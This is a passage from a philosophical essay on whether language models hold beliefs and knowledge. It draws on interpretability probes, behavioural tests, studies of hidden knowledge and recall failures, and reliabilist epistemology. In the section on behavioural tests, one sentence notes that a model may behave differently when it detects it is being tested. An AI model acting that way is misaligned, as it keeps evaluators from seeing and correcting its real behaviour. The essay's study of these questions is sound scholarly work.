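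More recent work has not produced a general method for identifying which contents caused an output. Mendozza and Søgaard steered activations along a direction of truth, which affects whether a model accepts a sentence but does not show which sentence the model is using. Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that a complete account of a model's mechanisms had proved difficult to obtain. Anthropic's team was turning from that aim to safety work that could bring benefits within 18 months. It was having more success translating a model's internal activity into text, and Anthropic already used monitors based on such tools, although the team did not consider them reliable enough to be the main safeguard.

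The mechanisms might have separate contents even though a full explanation is difficult, since the contents could be hard to find or too numerous to list. But the turn to translation fits Schwitzgebel's point about Cynthia. A tool might translate the same activity as "Texas", "the state Dallas is in" or "a large southern state", and all three could be good translations. Researchers can use any of them to predict what the model will do without deciding which is exactly right.

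### Whether behaviour is a better test

In *Interpretability Propositional and Mechanistic Needs Behavior*, Daniel Friedman and Eamon Duede argue that probes and interventions are too fragile to show which mental states a model has. They think researchers should instead begin by observing what the model does in a wide range of situations.

Their main example is the difference between believing something and accepting it. A builder may budget for timber at its highest past price without believing it will cost that much. This assumption guides what the builder does and has to fit with the rest of the plan, so a probe could easily misclassify it as a belief. The philosopher Michael Bratman distinguished the two by arguing that what a person accepts can change with what is at stake, while what they believe should stay the same across situations unless the evidence changes. So to find out whether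 a model believes that a bridge is safe, researchers could vary the consequences of being wrong and, separately, the evidence about the bridge, since a probe applied to only one kind of sentence would not detect the difference.

Friedman and Duede borrow an argument that John Krakauer and colleagues made about neuroscience in 2017. Nobody could discover flight by examining a single ostrich feather. Biologists first have to see birds flying, and can then ask how feathers contribute. In another example, researchers studying how weakly electric fish respond to electrical signals at first applied signals to the whole fish. They didn't realise that prey produce much more localised signals until they watched the fish catching prey. When they imitated those signals, they found a filtering mechanism that they would otherwise have missed.

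Friedman and Duede treat conversation as a language model's natural environment. Researchers can vary this environment by changing the model's training or standing instructions, the kind of prompt, the tools available to the model and how much of the earlier conversation it can use. Varying it can also change how we interpret findings about a model's internals. When Claude 3.5 Haiku was writing a rhyming couplet, for example, features for one possible final word influenced the line even when the model ended it with another. The philosopher Iwan Williams takes such influence as evidence against the model having had a firm intention. Friedman and Duede reply that people also keep a second plan in mind while they carry out the first, so the internal finding alone does not establish whether the model had a firm intention.

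Friedman and Duede are right that a representation's influence on one output does not show what kind of attitude it is. We cannot tell from the Dallas experiment, for instance, whether the model believed that Dallas is in Texas or merely accepted it to complete the sentence. Behaviour, however, can show that a model treats something as true across many situations, but not which of several sufficient beliefs produced a given answer, which is what we wanted to know about Clouseau. A model may also behave differently when it detects a test, as they acknowledge.

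Their argument does not directly support dispositionalism either. They want to predict and guide what models do, and they think researchers can often do this without deciding whether models have mental states in the traditional sense. A representationalist could follow all their advice about experiments and still hold that a belief is an inner state that the experiments help to find.

### Removing a single belief

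The most informative experiment would combine the two methods. Researchers would carry out the kind of damage test that Evans's account suggests by removing from a model's weights only the information that Dallas is in Texas. They would then test the model in many kinds of conversation. It should no longer name Austin as the capital of Dallas's state, apply Texas law to a lease in Dallas or include Dallas in a tour of Texas. It should still say that Houston is in Texas and that Dallas has a large airport. To make sure that they had removed the information and not just blocked it, the researchers would also have to check that the model could not recover it when asked in other ways.

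If this worked, Ramsey and colleagues' argument would fail for that fact, because the weights would have contained something that could act, or be absent, on its own. On the intermediate view, the result would be almost exactly what is needed to show that the model had tacitly known the fact. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum would also ask whether what the researchers removed had parts for Dallas and for Texas that contributed to other thoughts.

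A dispositionalist would say that before the experiment the model believed that Dallas is in Texas, and that afterwards it did not, because its dispositions had changed. The experiment would have located the basis of the belief, but we would not have needed the experiment to show that the model had the belief.

The views differ more if the experiment fails. If every attempt to remove the fact about Dallas also damaged the model's knowledge of chemistry and French grammar, propositional modularity would be false of the model. Anyone who made it a condition of belief would have to conclude that the model had never believed that Dallas is in Texas. On the intermediate view, its answers would only have conformed to the fact. Schwitzgebel would still count the model as having believed it, as long as the model had answered, reasoned and responded to evidence about Dallas as a believer would. If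 the attempts damaged only closely related facts, such as that Dallas is north of Houston, this would not be much of a problem for any of the three views, because people also tend to lose closely related beliefs together.

Nobody has removed a single belief from a person in this way. Brain damage usually affects whole groups of memories or abilities, and people revise particular beliefs in response to evidence. We attribute beliefs to one another without knowing whether such a removal would work, so it would be odd to make its success a condition of belief only for networks.

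## Whether a disposition to answer correctly is knowledge

Someone can believe that Canberra is the capital of Australia without knowing it, for example if they pointed at a map with their eyes shut and believed that whatever city they landed on was the capital. So even if a network has everything that belief requires, it might not know anything.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Analysis of Knowledge* sets out the traditional analysis, on which a person knows P if and only if P is true, they believe P, and they are justified in believing it. The justification condition excludes lucky guesses. Someone who is sure for no reason that a coin will land tails does not know that it will, even if it does.

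Edmund Gettier argued in *Is Justified True Belief Knowledge?* (1963) that these conditions are not enough for knowledge, because a justified belief can be true by luck. In one of the encyclopedia's examples, James sees what looks like a dog in a field and believes that there is a dog there. He is looking at a perfect robot copy, but a real dog is hiding a few feet away. His belief is true and justified, yet he doesn't seem to know that there is a dog in the field. Philosophers have not agreed on a further condition that would exclude all such cases, but most think that knowledge requires some connection to the truth that does not depend on luck.

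People also use "know" more loosely. If a teacher asks how many students know that Vienna is the capital of Austria, the right answer may just be the number who would say "Vienna". A chatbot easily counts as knowing in this sense, but it is harder to say whether it knows such things in the stricter sense.

### The unconfident examinee

Nearly all philosophers accept that knowing something includes believing it. Colin Radford challenged this in 1966 with the example of Jean, who is certain that he knows no English history. When someone asks him for dates, he feels that he is guessing, but many of his answers are right, including 1603 for the death of Elizabeth I. He once learned these dates and has not entirely forgotten them. Radford concluded that Jean knows that Elizabeth died in 1603 but does not believe it. David Armstrong replied that the case was too unclear to test a theory of knowledge.

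Myers-Schulz and Schwitzgebel (2011), in *Knowing That P Without Believing That P*, tested whether people without philosophical training would agree with Radford. They gave each passer-by on a university campus one of five stories and asked either whether the character knew something or whether the character believed it. Thirty people answered each version. In the story based on Radford's, Kate has revised the date of Elizabeth's death many times, but she panics when the teacher announces one minute is left. She can't recall the date, so she writes "1603" as a guess. Another story was about Ben and the closed bridge.

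| Story | "Knows" | "Believes" |
|---|---|---|
| Kate writes the right date but thinks she is guessing | 87% | 37% |
| Ben has read that the bridge is closed but drives towards it | 67% | 50% |
| Juliet, a professor, has good evidence that athletes are as capable as her other students but treats them as less intelligent | 63% | 23% |
| Jamie has just seen a film about aliens that hatch in taps, and shouts when a friend turns on a tap | 83% | 30% |
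| Tim has seen plenty of evidence of his wife's affair but insists that she is faithful | 87% | 67% |

Across the five stories, 77 per cent of people attributed knowledge and only 41 per cent attributed belief. In a version where Kate wrote the wrong date, and so could not have known it, only 27 per cent said that she believed it. This suggests that people were not avoiding "believes" just because "knows" was a stronger word for the same thing. More awkwardly, 77 per cent said Kate "thought" that Elizabeth died in 1603. Myers-Schulz and Schwitzgebel suggest that some people took "thought" to mean "guessed".

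Rose and Schaffer (2012), in *Knowledge Entails Dispositional Belief*, distinguish two senses of "believe" to defend the standard view that knowledge entails belief. Kate has no occurrent belief about the date, because she can't bring it to mind, but she does have a dispositional belief. Her panic masks it, just as packing material masks a glass's fragility. When Rose and Schaffer reworded the questions to bring out the dispositional sense, people's answers fitted the standard view. *God Knows (but Does God Believe?)* (2013) reports four more studies and concludes that philosophers should not take the standard view for granted.

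Rose and Schaffer's reply is convincing about Kate, who will probably remember the date an hour later. It is less convincing about Juliet, because her prejudice is a lasting obstacle. They can still count her as a believer, since by dispositional belief they mean only that information is available to the mind. On Schwitzgebel's account, which requires much more, she is an in-between case. Whether knowledge includes belief therefore depends partly on how demanding a notion of belief we use.

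### Capacity and tendency

Myers-Schulz and Schwitzgebel take their own explanation from Ryle, who classed "know" as a capacity verb and "believe" as a tendency verb. Knowing something means being able to get it right, while believing it means being inclined to act and think in certain ways. A juggler may be able to keep six balls in the air but drop them on most attempts. Similarly, Juliet can act on what she has learned about athletes, but usually doesn't. Myers-Schulz and Schwitzgebel offer this only as a possible alternative to the standard view, and accept that nobody could have the capacity without at least a little of the tendency.

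Capacity and tendency can separate in a language model too. Chatbot software usually picks each token partly at random, giving likelier tokens a better chance. Suppose that a model has a 5 per cent chance of answering some question correctly on any one attempt. It will usually be wrong, so it fails the first condition for belief\*, which requires consistent answers. But if someone asks it 100 times in separate conversations, then:

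P(at least one right answer) = 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.994

Being able to produce the right answer on rare occasions is not enough for knowledge, because a program that named cities at random would also eventually answer "Canberra" when asked for the capital of Australia. A capacity to get something right requires the model to favour the right answer over the wrong ones in some way, even if it does not usually give that answer.

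### Right answers that a model never gives

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, looked for models that favour the right answer internally without giving it. They measured how well a model knows the answer to a question by pairing every correct answer with every plausible wrong one:

K = pairs in which the correct answer scores higher / all pairs

The scores can come from the model's output probabilities, such as how likely it is to produce each answer or how likely it is to output "True" when asked whether the answer is correct. They can also come from a linear probe on its activations. If K is higher with the probe than with any score based on outputs, the model has what the researchers call hidden knowledge.

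One question was which company makes the Volvo B58, which is a bus, but BMW makes an engine called the B58. Google's Gemma 2 9B gave "BMW" a probability of 0.761 and "Volvo" only 0.012. The list had two correct answers ("Volvo" and "Volvo Buses") and four wrong ones, which makes eight pairs of one correct and one wrong answer. The model's probabilities of producing each answer put three pairs in the right order, so K was 3/8. The probe ordered all eight correctly, so K was 1.

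Gekhman and colleagues asked three models of 7 to 9 billion weights about 1,700 questions concerning spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors, and sampled 1,000 answers to each. On average, K was 40 per cent higher with the probe than with the best score based on outputs. The difference ranged from 14 per cent for a Llama model to 57 per cent for Gemma. For 56 per cent of the questions, every sampled answer was wrong, so the researchers added the correct answer to the list. In 9 per cent of all the questions, the probe ranked this added answer above every wrong one, although the model had not produced it in 1,000 attempts.

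A perfect ranking does not mean that the model accepts the answer. The probe's score is supposed to be the probability that an answer is correct, and it was 0.465 for "Volvo Buses", 0.080 for "Volvo", and even lower for the BMW answers. The probe therefore rated all of these answers as more likely wrong than right. The researchers also point out that K does not test related facts, such as whether a model that ranks Paris first as the capital of France also has the information that Paris is in France.

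Such probes may also not detect anything specific to the model. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict from a question alone whether a model would answer it correctly. Probes on another model's activations often did just as well, because models tend to get the same questions wrong. On factual questions that one model got right and the other got wrong, a probe on the model's own activations had an advantage of only about 5 per cent. This is less of a problem for the measurements of K, which compare several answers to the same question, so the question's difficulty cannot explain how the answers are ranked.

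### Failures of recall

In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) later found a similar gap without using probes. They tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as encoded if the model could usually supply it when given the passage that preceded it in the original article. They counted it as known only if the model usually answered each of four questions correctly, which asked about the fact in both directions and in two wordings. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, then among the leading models, encoded 95 to 98 per cent of the facts, but failed to recall 26 to 34 per cent without reasoning first and 11 to 12 per cent with reasoning. Calderon and colleagues suggest that what looks like hidden knowledge may be recall that depends on context, where models produce a fact when the question resembles the text they learned it from.

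Reasoning helps models answer these questions, which is surprising because there is nothing to work out. In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with the words "Let me think", repeated to the same length. On one test, accuracy was 20.6 per cent without reasoning and 26.2 per cent with the repeated words, so the extra computation helped even without any content. Recalling related facts helped more, as it often does for a person trying to remember a name. But when the model made up some of those facts, its final answer was more likely to be wrong. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) found that models do not by default reason in the way that best retrieves what they have stored, and that further training improves this.

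A smaller hint can also be enough. In *On the Tip of the Tongue*, Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026) gave 16 models only the first token of the right answer. On English questions whose answers had two or more tokens, this corrected between a fifth and a half of each model's errors. The token may give the answer away, since someone told that the host of the 1900 Olympics starts with "P" might guess Paris. The researchers therefore also tried wrong first tokens that suited the same type of answer and had about the same probability under the model. The four models in this test were more confident in continuing from the correct token in 60 to 67 per cent of cases, where chance would be 50. This is evidence that models recognise some answers they fail to produce, but the effect is modest.

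### What the three views make of these cases

On Schwitzgebel's account, Gemma does not believe\* that Volvo makes the B58, because it nearly always answers BMW. He could still say that Gemma knows this if it can pick out the right answer from options or reach that answer by reasoning, since these are the model's own dispositions. When only a probe reveals the right answer, the capacity to get it right belongs more to the researchers and their probe than to the model.

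Representationalists can say that the model has stored the fact but failed to retrieve it. Rose and Schaffer describe Kate this way, with the date in her "belief box" and panic blocking the pipe from the box to consciousness. But a pattern that never affects the model's answers fails Herrmann and Levinstein's criterion of use. So representationalists too have more reason to attribute a belief when a hint or reasoning leads the model to use the fact than when only a probe can find it.

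On the intermediate view, the question is whether a single cause explains why the model can recognise an answer, complete it after a hint and reach it by reasoning. Sok and colleagues found some overlap between the errors that a hint corrected and those that reasoning corrected. When Llama 3.1 8B was given 16 attempts at reasoning per question, it solved 77 per cent of the errors that the hint had corrected at least once, compared with 59 per cent of all its errors. A common cause would produce this overlap, but so would differences in difficulty between questions. Finding a common cause would also not show that the model knows the answer in the ordinary sense, because Davies's tacit knowledge does not require truth and even the edited model that placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome could have had it.

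### The dictionary

*Are language models rational?* compares language models to dictionaries and animal tracks in the snow to distinguish what a model knows from what people can find out by using it. People can learn a great deal from a dictionary even though it knows nothing. If knowledge were only a capacity to yield truths, a good dictionary would know more about words than almost anyone.

A defender of the capacity account can answer that only the reader gets anything right or wrong, by looking up the word, understanding the entry and applying it. Piccinini and Hetherington, in *Knowing That as Knowing How*, also require more of a knower: to know that P is to know how to represent P, ground that representation in the fact that P, and use it to guide action when needed. A dictionary may contain an accurate entry for "oasis", but it cannot use the entry to find water.

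Unlike a dictionary, a chatbot can use the fact that Paris is the capital of France in tasks such as planning a trip. But the comparison with a dictionary does fit the 9 per cent of questions where only the probe found the right answer, because the model could do very little with the answer that researchers extracted from it.

This answer also brings knowledge closer to belief, because being able to use a fact in many different tasks is a large part of the pattern of dispositions for believing it. A model could have this capacity and often fail to exercise it. But the more tasks we require the model to be capable of, the more it will resemble Ben or Juliet, who already have part of the pattern for belief.

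### Whether training on text links a network to the truth

Knowledge also requires a belief to be connected to the truth by more than luck. Reliabilists hold that a belief is justified if the process that produced it tends to produce true beliefs, even if the believer cannot defend the belief or does not know how they acquired it. This account suits a network, which has no access to a record of its training.

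The reliabilist case for the network is strong for well-known facts. People write that Paris is the capital of France largely because it is. If France had moved its capital to Lyon a century ago, they would have written that instead, and the network would have been trained to output "Lyon". Its answer therefore depends on the facts through the people who wrote about them. A child who learns the capital from an atlas is connected to the facts in the same way, and few would doubt that the child can know it.

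The main objection is that developers train the network to predict text, so at best it is reliable about what people write. If everyone had written "Lyon" while the government stayed in Paris, the network would have answered "Lyon", but so would the child with the atlas. People can know things by relying on others, as long as those others are in fact honest and competent.

The objection has more force where common word associations are a poor guide to the facts. Barack Obama's name often appears near "Chicago". Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* that this can lead a model to give Chicago as his birthplace, when he was born in Honolulu. The same association would give the right answer to a question about where he taught law.

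Cheang and colleagues identified errors that depended on the subject's name by blocking the flow of information from the name and measuring how much the model's output changed. Llama 3 8B gave 3,506 correct answers and 1,406 wrong ones that depended strongly on the name. Inside the model, these errors looked much like correct recall. Methods for detecting errors from a model's internal states or output probabilities scored 0.48 to 0.69 on them, where 0.5 is chance, but 0.86 to 0.93 on errors that did not depend on the name. Cheang and colleagues conclude that a model's internal states mainly reflect whether it is recalling something, not whether what it recalls is true.

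A model that says "Chicago" only because of this association is like Henry in another of the encyclopedia's examples, who drives through a county full of fake barns and happens to look at the only real one. He is right that it is a barn, but he would have said the same about any of the fakes, so he doesn't seem to know. A model that often guesses when it lacks an answer is in a similar position, because some of its guesses will be right.

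Whether the model's process counts as reliable also depends on how we describe it. A good model is very reliable at answering questions about the capitals of large countries, but much less reliable when it answers with whatever occurs most often with a familiar name. Philosophers call this the generality problem, and it arises for people as well. The choice of description hardly matters for Paris, because the model does well under any reasonable one, but it could determine whether a correct answer about an obscure record label or a minor author counts as knowledge.

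The connection to the truth can also fail when the answers are perfectly stable. Suppose a model learned the claim about Roman concrete that Slocum and colleagues chose because they thought it was false, and chemists later discovered that it was true. On a dispositional account, the model would then have a true belief, and it would give the right answer every time, but only by luck. A second model that learned the claim from the chemists' own reports might have exactly the same weights, but there would be a much stronger case that it knew the claim was true. The two models would have the same dispositions and representations, so neither their behaviour nor their weights could show which of them had knowledge. To find out, we would have to look at where their training text came from.
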